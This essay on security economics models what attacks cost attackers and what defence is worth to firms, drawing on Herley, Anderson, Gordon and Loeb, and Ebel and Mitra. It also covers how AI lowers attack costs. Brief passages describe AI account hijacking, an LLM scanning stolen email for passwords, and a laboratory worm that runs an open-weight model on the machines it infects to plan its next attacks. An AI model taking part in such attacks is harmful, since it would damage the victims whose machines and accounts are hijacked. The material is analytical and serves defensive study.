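# The economics of cyberattacks that run on their victims' resources

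## What an attack costs and who pays for it

Cyberattacks cost money to carry out. Attackers who want a profit must find a weakness, build or buy the tools to exploit it, reach their victims and turn whatever they steal into cash. Some shift part of this cost to other people. A spammer relies on the recipients' mail servers to process the messages. The operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, uses other people's electricity and internet connections. Thieves who get into a company's cloud account rent computers in the company's name. In all these cases, each additional victim costs the attacker very little.

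Computer scientists and economists study such problems in a field called security economics. Some people date the field to a December 2001 talk by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge. In *Security Economics*, his later account of the field, Anderson says the story is more complex. He had been working at Berkeley with the economist Hal Varian, and the first workshop on the subject followed in June 2002.

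### The attacker's costs

An attacker pays a fixed cost, F, once for tools, skills and set-up, regardless of the number of targets. Each target adds a marginal cost, c, so the total cost of attacking N targets is F + cN. Ordinary software has a similar cost structure, with an expensive first copy and very cheap later ones.

Attacks differ mostly in how much each additional victim adds to the cost. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, distinguished scalable attacks, where doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, from non-scalable ones, where cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. Phishing emails and viruses are scalable. Guessing someone's password from the name of their dog is not, because the attacker has to research each victim. Herley pointed out that most known types of attack are non-scalable, even though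 the ones most people see every day are scalable.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the fixed cost of finding the weakness and writing the code to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. The fixed cost therefore helps explain why attackers have left less popular programs alone, despite their weaker protection.

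### Four ways to use the victim's resources

Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose choice caused it. Attackers create externalities in at least four ways, and one operation can combine several of them.

Spam uses its recipients' time and mail servers. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of loss for each dollar earned. This ratio compares American losses with worldwide revenue, so on these estimates the global ratio must be higher.

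Botnets use hijacked devices and their bandwidth. The operator can send spam from the devices or have them flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The owner of a hijacked computer may notice nothing worse than a slow connection, and most of the harm is to the website.

Other attackers run up charges on accounts that belong to someone else. Cryptojacking means mining cryptocurrency on another person's machine or cloud account. AI account hijacking, also called LLMjacking, means using or reselling AI services at the account holder's expense. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a case from the security research group Unit 42 in which unauthorized traffic produced nearly $1 million in charges before the victim contained it. Business Standard (2026), covering a report by the security company CrowdStrike, described "cost harvesting", in which attackers generate AI activity only to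 inflate the victim's bill. A model that assumes attackers seek profit is of little use for explaining cost harvesting.

Finally, an attack can run its own AI model on the machines it takes over. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, in a closed laboratory. The worm used the processors of the machines it infected to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and used the model to plan its next attacks.

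### When a target becomes worth attacking

Suppose an attacker must spend $20,000 before the first attack and expects to take an average of $40 per target, including failures. For example, one target in a hundred might yield $4,000 and the rest nothing. If each target costs $100 to attack, the attacker loses $60 per target on average and cannot break even at any volume. If each costs $10, the average target contributes $30 towards the fixed cost, and the attacker breaks even after about 667 targets. If each costs nothing, the attacker breaks even after 500.

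The same sum works for poorer targets. The table gives the number an attacker must reach to recover the $20,000.

| Cost per target | Expected take of $40 | Expected take of $5 | Expected take of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | never | never | never |
| $10 | 667 | never | never |
| $1 | 513 | 5,000 | never |
| $0 | 500 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

A $40 target becomes worth attacking when the cost of an attack falls from $100 to $10, and removing the last dollar of cost hardly matters. A $5 target becomes worth attacking only once the cost drops below $5, and a 50-cent target only once it drops below 50 cents. The last step to zero therefore matters most to people and firms with little to steal, provided that there are enough of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this reasoning to organizations that were once not worth an attacker's time. Formal models of target choice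 refine this reasoning, mainly by adding the cost of telling good targets from bad.

An experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests how low the figure in the first column may already be for one task, searching email for passwords and other secrets. They used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A conventional scanner cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A large language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 for the whole set, or about 40 to 67 cents an employee, which is far more than the scanner but surely far less than a human reader. These figures cover only the search. The attacker must still get into the mailbox beforehand and make money from the contents afterwards.

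### Why zero cash cost is not zero cost

Those other steps are one reason to doubt the bottom row of the table. Herley argued that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target all the time, and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic. There is also no reason to expect that a script that finds dozens of victims today will find dozens more tomorrow, and somebody has to pay for the servers behind it.

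Above all, an attacker still has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept a reversible payment and send it on by an irreversible route. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Stolen passwords are plentiful but mules are scarce, so cashing out is the bottleneck stage, the one that stays expensive when the others become cheap. If each victim in the example required $10 of a mule's services, the attacker would still be in the $10 row even if computing were free.

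A second reason is that stolen resources have other uses. Using a resource for an attack has an opportunity cost, which is what the resource would have earned in its best other use, even if no cash changes hands. Hijacked computers have a market price. In *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues describe infiltrating four services that sold access to infected machines, between August 2010 and February 2011. Buyers paid $100 to $180 per thousand machines in the most sought-after countries, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 per thousand in the least popular regions. Stolen AI access is also resold, and the security company Sysdig traced some of it to an underground marketplace on Telegram and Discord.

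At 2011 prices, an attacker who uses up one American machine on each target gives up 10 to 18 cents a time. For targets worth 50 cents each, this raises the break-even point from 40,000 to between 50,000 and 62,500, and targets worth less than 10 cents are no longer worth attacking. If one machine can attack a thousand targets, the effect nearly disappears. The price also overstates what the attacker gives up, because these sales were not exclusive. Caballero and colleagues saw the services install several customers' programs on the same computer, so a botnet operator can sell access to a machine and keep using it. But each extra program makes the owner more likely to notice the infection and remove it.

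*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a way to calculate that loss. In its model, an attacker has a means of entry, such as an unknown software flaw, and must decide whether to use it now or save it. Let V be its value, S the chance that it survives the year if used, P the chance that it survives if not used, and w the discount factor for next year's value. Using it brings an immediate gain G and leaves an expected future value of wSV, while saving it leaves wPV. The cost of using it is the difference, w(P − S)V.

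Suppose w is 0.9, P is 0.8, S is 0.4 and the gain G is the same every year. Then V is G/(1 − wS), or about 1.56G. Each use costs about 56 cents in lost future income for every dollar it earns, so the attacker should still go ahead. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that when the stakes are constant, as they are for people who exploit stolen credit card data, the best policy is to use the resource at once and for as long as it lasts. Waiting is better for governments, whose stakes jump in a crisis. The model deals with entry to a particular target, and a hijacked computer is only roughly similar. But it suggests that the risk of losing a stolen machine reduces a criminal's profit more than it deters the criminal from using it.

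### The defender's costs, and other people's

A defender also adds up two costs, its spending on security and its expected loss from a breach. The breach probability function links them by giving the chance of a breach at each level of spending. That chance falls as spending rises, usually by less with each extra dollar. In the invented figures below, a breach costs a firm $100,000 and costs outsiders, such as customers whose data leaks, another $100,000.

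| Security spending | Chance of a breach | Spending plus the firm's expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | 6% | $7,000 | $13,000 |
| $2,000 | 4% | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| $3,000 | 3.2% | $6,200 | $9,400 |
| $4,000 | 2.8% | $6,800 | $9,600 |

A firm that considers only its own losses stops spending at $2,000, though $3,000 would be better if everyone's losses were counted. Even a careful, well-informed firm would stop there, because it does not bear the rest of the cost.

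In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the paper behind his 2001 talk, Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives were at least as much to blame for insecurity as technical failings. His central point was that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. Engineers at the time tended to treat insecurity as a technical problem that better access controls and firewalls would fix.

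His best evidence came from fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless until they suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, which suggests that higher spending doesn't explain the difference. The comparison covers a few countries that differed in other ways too, so it cannot isolate the effect of the legal rule.

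In discussing botnets, Anderson used Varian's observation that people might gladly pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop that computer from taking part in an attack on Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson compared this to overgrazing on a village common, where each farmer gains from adding a sheep and everyone shares the damage.

### Defence, insurance and liability

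Cheap attacks make it harder for defenders to work out how much to spend, because the chance of a breach depends on what attackers find worthwhile. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacking a defended target becomes unprofitable once the chance of blocking the attack exceeds 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of the attack and b is the benefit if it succeeds. If a successful attack would yield $400 and each attempt costs $100, the defender must block more than 75% of attacks to make them unprofitable. The threshold rises to 97.5% if an attack costs $10 and 99.75% if it costs $1. If attacks cost nothing, no imperfect defence is enough.

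That condition leaves out the fixed cost, which the attacker must still recover from all targets together. If 10,000 such targets are in reach, the tool costs $20,000 and attacks cost nothing to run, the tool would lose money if defences blocked more than 99.5% of attempts on average, but no single defender can bring that about. Defensive spending can also provoke a response from the attacker. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender who invests more in AI raises the attacker's return on AI, because there is more defence to wear down. This leaves open how much one firm should spend if its spending may no longer deter attackers.

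Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are unconnected, so that everyone's premiums cover the losses of a few. An attack that costs almost nothing to extend to new victims can hit many policyholders at once, and this correlated risk forces insurers to hold more capital and charge for it. Past claims may also be a poor basis for setting premiums, since some date from years when many small firms were not worth attacking. It is unclear how much more expensive cover should become, or whether some attacks are too widespread to insure at all.

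When the attacker is out of reach, one traditional principle in the economics of law is that the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply, should pay. Varian proposed that the operators of the networks from which a flood of traffic comes should bear its cost, since they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. With a stolen AI account or a worm that carries its own model, the cost could also fall on the account holder, the cloud provider, the maker of the flawed software or the developer of the model, and it is much less obvious which party could have stopped the attack most cheaply.

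## Models of the attacker: which targets are worth attacking

In Herley's model, a target is worth attacking only if the expected take, counting failures as well as successes, exceeds the total cost of all the stages, from finding the target to cashing out. Making one stage free opens up new targets only if the other stages are cheap enough.

Suppose an attacker expects to take $8 from the average target. Whoever converts it to cash keeps 40%, or $3.20. Researching the target and answering its replies takes $5 of labor, and computing costs 50 cents, so the attack loses 70 cents on average. The table shows the effect of lowering some of these costs, and its last column gives the smallest expected take that would cover them.

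| | Cash-out fee | Labour | Computing | Profit per target | Smallest take worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker pays for everything | $3.20 | $5.00 | $0.50 | −$0.70 | $9.17 |
| Free computing | $3.20 | $5.00 | $0 | −$0.20 | $8.33 |
| Labour at 10 cents | $3.20 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $4.20 | $1.00 |
| Labour at 10 cents and free computing | $3.20 | $0.10 | $0 | $4.70 | $0.17 |

Free computing alone adds only the targets with an expected take between $8.33 and $9.17, so the $8 target still isn't worth attacking. Cheap labour alone adds every target down to $1. Computing then makes up most of the remaining cost apart from the fee, and making it free as well lowers the minimum worthwhile take to 17 cents. Stolen computing is therefore worth most to an attacker who has already automated the human work.

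Stolen computing can also be the reason an attacker automates. Suppose an AI model could do the $5 of human work but would use $6 of computing. An attacker who pays for computing would keep the human, while one who steals it would switch to the model and make $4.80 per target.

Unlike a flat fee, the 40% fee shrinks with the take, so it never rules out a small target by itself. If cashing out cost $3.20 per victim whatever the amount, the floor in the last row would be $3.30. The cost of money mules looks more like a flat fee, since each mule can handle only one or two thefts.

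### Thieves who reuse one flaw

Most firms run the same packaged software as thousands of others, so a thief can spread the cost of finding a flaw over every firm that has it. A firm that compares the cost of breaking in with the value of its own data alone will therefore feel safer than it is. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) calculates what such a flaw is worth to two kinds of thief.

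A serial thief uses the same software flaw to rob one firm after another, and each use may expose the flaw and lead the software's maker to repair it. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, L the loot, p the chance of conviction, Q the penalty and x the chance that one use exposes the flaw. Each attempt is worth sL − pQ on average. The thief can expect 1/x uses, so the flaw is worth (sL − pQ)/x.

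Suppose a successful theft yields $10,000, six attempts in ten succeed, and each attempt carries a 1% risk of a penalty equivalent to $100,000 and a 5% chance of exposing the flaw it uses. Each attempt is then worth $5,000 on average, and the flaw, which lasts 20 attempts on average, is worth $100,000. Doubling the chance of exposure halves the flaw's value to $50,000. Halving the chance of success instead cuts it to $40,000, because the expected penalty stays the same. A thief has no financial reason to look for a flaw that costs more to find than it is worth.

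With the same numbers, a serial thief might leave small firms alone even if breaking in were free. Robbing a firm that yields $1,000 carries a 5% risk of losing a flaw worth $100,000, an expected loss of $5,000. As long as plenty of $5,000 firms remain, the small one isn't worth the risk. But if the thief could replace the flaw for $10,000, the expected loss would fall to $500 and the small firm would be worth robbing. Cheaper ways of finding flaws can therefore expose small firms even if the cost of each attack stays the same.

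Schechter and Smith also concluded that firms known for sharing what they learn from attacks are less attractive to a serial thief, because their sharing makes exposure more likely. They pointed to a study of household burglary, which found fewer break-ins at homes that showed signs the owners would report one. Burglars can see such signs from the street, but a thief abroad may not know which firms share information.

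A parallel thief automates the attack and hits as many firms as possible before anyone can repair the flaw. Schechter and Smith assume that one alarm can make the thief lose the loot from all the targets, for example because firms secure their machines again before the thief has collected. This risk limits the number of targets. The thief adds a target only if its loot, times the chance of getting away with the whole operation, exceeds the loot from all the others times the added risk of losing it.

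If each target adds a tenth of a percentage point to the thief's risk of losing everything, and all targets are worth the same to the thief, the best number to attack is about 500, which raises that risk to 50%. This calculation doesn't include the cost of computing. The added risk makes the thief stop there even if attacking another firm is free.

That protection depends on the firms having different defences. If they all run the same one, an attack that gets past one firm gets past the rest, so attacking more firms adds almost no risk and the limit disappears. The assumption that the attacker loses everything after one alarm is also harsh, because thieves in countries that won't extradite them can usually keep whatever has already arrived.

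Automation had other drawbacks in 2003. An automated program had to recognize valuables without human help, so it would take less from each victim, and one wrong guess about a firm's defences could expose the operation. Both problems are smaller for a worm that uses an AI model to plan each attack, like the one Guan and colleagues built.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

The distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks goes back to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010), which compares Carl, a mass attacker, with Klara, who spends time on each target. Each attacker's revenue is the number of people reached multiplied by the share who fall for the attack and the average amount taken from each victim.

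Herley took a spam campaign of 350 million emails that earned about $2,800 and assumed it just broke even, meaning it also cost about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each target at the minimum wage can reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

Klara can't make up that difference by being more persuasive. In an experiment Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalized one, 4.5 times as many. She needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them. Wealth suits her because it is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. She leaves nearly everyone else alone, including people who take no precautions.

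These figures imply a wage of $7.25 an hour, so Klara must expect at least $7.25 from the average person she attacks. If an AI model did the hour's work on each person for 10 cents, she could reach 28,000 people for $2,800. She would then need an average of only 10 cents from each, so many more people would be worth attacking. She still couldn't afford to attack everyone, as Carl does. On Herley's figures, personalizing the messages in that spam campaign would be profitable only if it cost less than about two thousandths of a cent per message, and 10 cents is about 5,000 times that.

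Florêncio and Herley (2011) used a similar argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* to explain why so many careless people come to no harm. In one survey, 90% of users reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. The security maxim that a system is only as strong as its weakest link holds for one person facing one determined attacker, but the roughly two billion people then online couldn't each have an attacker of their own.

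An attacker who targets many people also has to cover the cost of the attempts that fail. A dog's name may occasionally be the password to a bank account, but Florêncio and Herley argued that finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than it brought in. So a bad password habit can be fairly safe as long as few people share it and outsiders can't tell who they are. Attackers also reduce each other's returns, since several may target the same easy victims and find that someone else has already emptied the account.

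The low rate of harm fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. As Florêncio and Herley acknowledge, banks catch some fraudulent transfers, and that would keep the rate down even if attackers targeted everyone.

### The cost of attacking the wrong people

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target "viable" if attacking it would be profitable. Let d be the viable share of the population, G the net gain from a viable target and C the cost of an attack. Attacking everyone is profitable if d is greater than C/(G + C).

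If each viable target yields $1,000 and each attack costs $10, at least 1% of the population must be viable for the attacks to cover their cost. At 10 cents an attack, one person in 10,000 is enough. If attacks cost nothing, a single viable person in the whole population makes them profitable.

When too few people are viable, the attacker has to guess who is from clues such as address or occupation. Guessing more cautiously wastes fewer attacks but misses more viable people. Herley calculated the best compromise for an attacker who can pick the viable person from a random pair, one viable and one not, 90% of the time. The first two rows below follow his example, with a gain of $10 from each viable target. The third applies his formula to a cheaper attack.

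| Viable share of population | Cost per attack | Share of viable people attacked | Attacks per 10,000 people | Victims per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.00 | 82% | 2,456 | 818 |
| 1% | $1.00 | 34% | 163 | 34 |
| 1% | $0.10 | 82% | 1,884 | 82 |

When viable people become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24, because the attacker also stops attacking most of the viable people who remain. If the cost of an attack then falls tenfold, the attacker returns to the trade-off in the first row, and the number of victims rises by a factor of 2.4 while the number of attacks rises by a factor of nearly 12. Most of the extra attacks hit people who yield nothing, so a surge in attacks may come with a much smaller increase in successful thefts.

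The scam emails in the title also help their senders avoid wasted effort. Sending them costs almost nothing, but replying to everyone who answers takes a lot of work. Just over half of the emails in one online collection named Nigeria as the source of the money, which many people recognize as a sign of fraud. Herley argues that the absurd story puts off people who would have seen through the scam later, after the scammer had spent hours on them.

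If an AI model could handle the correspondence for a few cents, scammers would have less reason to put anyone off, so Herley's model implies that their opening emails should become more believable. That change would be a fairly direct sign that labour was no longer the main expense, although scammers might also write better emails because the tools make it easier.

Costly attacks make it hard to learn which targets are worth attacking. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. An attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending all of it without finding a victim, and then can't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. Cheaper attempts would let the attacker make enough of them to find out.

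Variety in people's weaknesses also protects them. In Herley's example, if the viable 1% had 20 different kinds of weakness, each requiring a separate attack, the share of them attacked would drop from 34% to about 2%, although just as many people would be vulnerable. This protection, too, weakens as the cost of a wasted attempt falls.

### When anyone can join in

The models so far have a single attacker. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) used a model from the economics of fishing to study phishing when anyone can take it up. Money that one phisher steals is no longer available to others, and victims tend to be more careful afterwards. Because no phisher can keep others out, newcomers keep arriving until the average phisher earns only what the same effort would earn elsewhere.

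Suppose phishers together spend E thousand hours a year on one pool of victims, and the average hour brings in 100 − E dollars. If they could earn $20 an hour doing something else, they will keep joining until E reaches 80. They then steal $1.6 million a year and are no better off than they would be doing something else. A single gang that controlled the pool would spend only 40,000 hours and steal $2.4 million, for a profit of $1.6 million after subtracting the $20 an hour it could have earned elsewhere.

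In this model, cheaper attacks lead to more attacks but less stolen money. If better tools let people with lower-paid alternatives take part, so that an hour costs only $5, effort rises to 95,000 hours and the amount stolen falls to $475,000. The first attackers to get the tools profit until the others catch up.

The result depends on starting from an overfished pool. If an hour had cost $120, nobody would have attacked these victims, and a fall to $60 would raise the amount stolen from nothing to $2.4 million. Herley and Florêncio didn't think phishing had many untouched victims left, since a survey had found that 66% of people had already received phishing emails. That was reasonable for ordinary phishing in 2008, but we can infer little from it about small firms that have never faced a tailored attack.

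One estimate put phishing losses in the United States at $61 million a year. It was based on the assumptions that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a fake site each year, that criminals got into half of those accounts, and that each of these victims lost $200. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market. If they had all been phishers and had shared the whole sum equally, each would have received about $540.

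The weak point of the estimate is the $200 figure, the median loss in a survey whose average was $886. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the average because a few exaggerated claims could have inflated it. But if some of those large losses were real, using the median makes the estimated total too low. They said the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Attackers may also misjudge whether a target is profitable. Herley and Florêncio expected many phishers to carry on at a loss, because stories of easy money draw in newcomers and hide the true odds. Experienced criminals can then earn more by selling tools to newcomers than by phishing. So attackers may still pursue an unprofitable target, at least for a time.

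An attack that earns little can still do a lot of damage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes the WannaCry worm of 2017, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It caused more than $4 billion in losses and brought in about $250,000, or roughly $16,000 of damage for each dollar paid. American prosecutors blamed North Korea, and the motive is still unclear, so the attack may not be typical of crime for profit.

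### Attacks that grow as they spread

An ordinary attacker with a budget of B can reach (B − F)/c targets, where F is the fixed cost and c the marginal cost per target. This formula doesn't hold for an attack that runs on the machines it captures, because each captured machine supplies computing power for more attempts. Its reach depends instead on whether each machine captures more than one other before its owner cleans it up.

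Suppose each infected machine tries 10 others a day and 2% of attempts succeed, so it captures 0.2 machines a day. If owners clean up 10% of infected machines each day, the total grows by 10% a day. A hundred machines become about 30,000 in two months, and the attacker spends nothing more. If better defences cut the success rate to 0.5%, the total shrinks by 5% a day, and the original hundred lead to only about a hundred more captures before the attack dies out. A larger budget would let the attacker start with more machines, but the total would still shrink.

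When attacks run on their victims' resources, a machine with nothing to steal on it can still be worth attacking if it can be used to launch further attacks. Its owner therefore can't rely on being poor for protection. A worm that carries its own AI model would need machines powerful enough to run the model. Many home computers couldn't host it, though it could still attack them from other machines.

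Herley objected to this kind of reasoning because using one infected machine to infect another explains how a botnet grows, but not how anyone makes money from it. With 30,000 machines, the attacker still has to sell access, extort the owners or find something valuable, and still bears the full costs of those stages. Growth removes the budget limit on getting in, but the attacker still has to recruit money mules.

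### Will cheap attacks reach people who are now left alone?

Many organizations defend themselves poorly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations". In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the previous year. There are far more poorly defended firms than skilled attackers, and people with the right skills can often earn a good living legally. One view is that the shortage of attackers' time has protected these firms.

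AI eases that shortage. It can make decisions during an attack, so one person can run many at once, and it lets people with little training attempt attacks that used to require more. It may also remove some of the clues investigators use to identify attackers, such as reused code and working hours, which would lower the expected penalty in Schechter and Smith's formula. In the $8 example, AI cuts the labour cost from $5 to 10 cents, which matters far more than free computing.

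Weak firms may also be slow to respond. Equifax, the American credit agency, found eight deficiencies in how it installed security updates years before its 2017 breach, and hadn't fixed them when attackers got in through software it had failed to update. The breach shows that knowing about a weakness may not be enough to get it fixed. It isn't an example of criminals moving down to small firms, because Equifax was a rich target and the attackers worked for the Chinese state.

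The argument that most people will not be attacked depends on a shortage of money mules. Herley thought this shortage explained why stolen passwords reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of the balances they unlocked. He gave the example of Matt Honan, a journalist whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and wiping his devices. Honan thought himself lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account, but Herley thought they would almost certainly have got little or nothing from it.

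If labour becomes cheap for everyone, attackers will compete for the same mules and push up their fees. In the $8 example, with labour at 10 cents and computing at 50 cents, the cash-out fee could rise from 40% to 92.5% before the attack stopped being profitable. Most of the gain from automation would then go to the people who turn the loot into cash, and their capacity would limit the number of successful thefts.

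This argument is strongest for theft from bank accounts. In a ransomware attack, the victim sends the money, and no bank can reverse a payment made in cryptocurrency. The thief may still have to pay someone to disguise where the money came from, but no longer needs a mule for every victim or two. Schechter and Smith had already described thieves who encrypt a victim's data and sell back the key. Herley also mentioned ransomware as a possible strategy that would work best on people without good backups. The thief must still negotiate with each victim, but a language model could plausibly do much of that work. So for extortion, the case for wider exposure seems stronger to me than the bottleneck argument.

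Both sides expect more attacks, so counting them won't settle the question. It would be more useful to track how many small organizations lose money to thieves and compare that with what criminals charge for each stage of an attack. If cheap attacks are reaching new victims, thieves should be collecting from organizations that used to have too little money to be worth attacking, and the price of cashing out should not rise sharply. If cashing out is the bottleneck, stolen passwords and access should get cheaper, mules and launderers should charge more, and the number of small victims who lose money should barely change.

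Such figures would still mix up changes in crime with changes in defence and in how many victims come forward. Comparing ransom payments with losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the same group of small firms would avoid some of this problem. If ransom payments rose while transfer losses stayed flat, it would suggest that attackers could now get into these firms cheaply, but that the difficulty of cashing out was still limiting bank thefts.

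## Models of the defender: how much protection is worth buying

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should pay to make a breach less likely. Their model is the standard one for security spending, but it takes the threat as given and leaves out the attacker's choices.

### Spending against a fixed threat

Their model describes a set of data by three numbers: the chance t that somebody attacks it, the chance v that an attack succeeds without further protection, and the loss λ from a breach. They multiply t by λ to get L, so the expected loss before any new spending is vL. Their breach probability function, S(z, v), gives the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends z on protection. It starts at v and falls as z rises, with diminishing returns, but never reaches zero.

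The firm wants to minimize the sum of its spending and expected loss, z + S(z, v)L. At the minimum, one more dollar of protection cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so −S′L = 1, where S′ is the slope of S with respect to spending.

Suppose an attack is certain, a breach costs $10,000, and a firm with no protection has a 75% chance of being breached. Let the chance of a breach be 0.75/(z + 1), where z is spending on protection in thousands of dollars, so the first $1,000 halves it. The best spending is then √7.5 − 1 thousand dollars, or about $1,740. It cuts the chance of a breach to 27% and brings spending plus expected loss to $4,480, against $7,500 for a firm that spends nothing. Another $100 would cut the expected loss by only $96.

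That firm spends 23% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of breach function the share never exceeds 1/e, about 37%. The reason is easiest to see in their second family, where each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that S = ve^(−kz). The best spending is then ln(kvL)/k. Dividing this by the expected loss, vL, gives a share of ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. This share peaks at 1/e when x = e. For breach functions of the form used in the example, v/(αz + 1), the share peaks at 25%.

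The 37% is a maximum, and a firm that treats it as a target will usually overspend. Greater vulnerability doesn't always justify more spending. For one breach function in the second family, with a loss of $400,000, protection is worth buying only if the initial vulnerability is between about 12% and 70%. Below that range the data are already safe enough, and above it spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb gave the example of a firm trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people could leak the news that monitoring them all would cost more than it saved.

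*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports that Baryshnikov and Lelarge separately proved the 37% ceiling for every breach function in which the percentage of remaining risk removed by an extra dollar never rises. Without that condition, the ceiling can fail. Hausken studied defences that become more effective per dollar at first, such as a monitoring system that does little until somebody is there to watch it, and found best spending above 37%. An upfront cost also raises the share worth spending. If the firm in the example had to pay $1,500 before its protection had any effect, buying it would still make sense, and the share would rise from 23% to 43%.

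For cheap attacks, the most important assumption in Gordon and Loeb's model is that the threat stays fixed however much the firm spends on protection. They thought firms have more influence over their own weaknesses than over who attacks them, which was reasonable for a single firm. But an attacker who chooses how often to try will respond to what the firm does.

### An attacker who keeps trying

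*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) added such an attacker by adapting a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The defender first picks a level of protection. The attacker sees that level and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, independently of earlier attempts. A success earns the attacker G, once.

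After y attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^y, so the attacker's expected profit is G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy. The attacker stays away if even the first bit of effort loses money, which happens when s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G). When c/G is small, this threshold is almost the same as s = c/G, the break-even point for a single attempt in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*.

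Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the price of deterrence. If the thief gains the $10,000 that the same firm loses, and an attempt costs $1,000, the firm must lower the chance of success per attempt to 9.5%, which costs $6,880. The price of deterrence is roughly inversely proportional to the cost of an attempt.

| Cost of an attempt | Price of deterrence | Best spending | Spending plus expected loss |
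|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $6,880 | $6,880 | $6,880 |
| $500 | $14,380 | $0 | $9,640 |
| $100 | $74,380 | $0 | $9,930 |

When each attempt costs the attacker $1,000, deterrence is the firm's best choice. Spending $1,740 on protection, which was right against a fixed threat, now does badly because it leaves each attempt a 27% chance of success. That is low enough that the attacker needs several attempts, but high enough to make those attempts profitable. The attacker makes about 3.6 attempts and gets in 69% of the time, and the firm's total cost is $8,610.

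When an attempt costs $500, deterring the attacker would cost the firm more than the theft would. Partial protection doesn't help, because the attacker makes up for it by trying more often. In this model, the firm does best by spending nothing and accepting a 96% chance of a breach.

The switch from full deterrence to lower spending is abrupt. With these numbers, full deterrence is best as long as an attempt costs at least $750. At $745 the best spending has fallen from about $9,400 to about $2,000, and below about $640 it is zero. But at $745 the firm's total cost varies by only about $50 whether it deters the attacker, spends $2,000 or spends nothing. The choice matters much more to the attacker, who is shut out in one case and almost sure to succeed in another.

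Optimal spending can also drop abruptly to zero as the starting vulnerability rises. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the firm's loss and the attacker's gain are both $100,000, and an attempt costs the attacker $10,000. A firm with a 50% vulnerability should pay about $23,900 for deterrence, which is 48% of its expected loss and above the 37% ceiling. The cost of deterrence rises to more than $90,000 as vulnerability nears 80%, and beyond that the firm should spend nothing.

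The model makes deterrence look easier than it is by assuming that attackers know their chance of success before they start. Real attackers may learn it only by attacking, and defences they cannot see will not deter them. The model also makes deterrence look harder than it is by leaving out the attacker's fixed cost, which would discourage some attacks. Ebel and Mitra listed large fixed costs as something to add.

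### Does a failed attack get a second chance?

The advice to spend nothing rests on the assumption that each attempt has the same chance of success, however many have failed before. If so, and if attempts are free, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in, whatever protection the firm has bought.

Now suppose instead that an attack that fails once would fail every time, as with a stolen password that no longer works or code that exploits a flaw the firm has repaired. Trying again gains nothing, so the chance of a breach is S even if attempts are free. With free attacks, the firm then faces Gordon and Loeb's problem with an attack certain to come, and the best spending is again $1,740. The same firm facing the same free attacks should therefore spend either $1,740 or nothing, depending on whether an attack that has failed could succeed if repeated.

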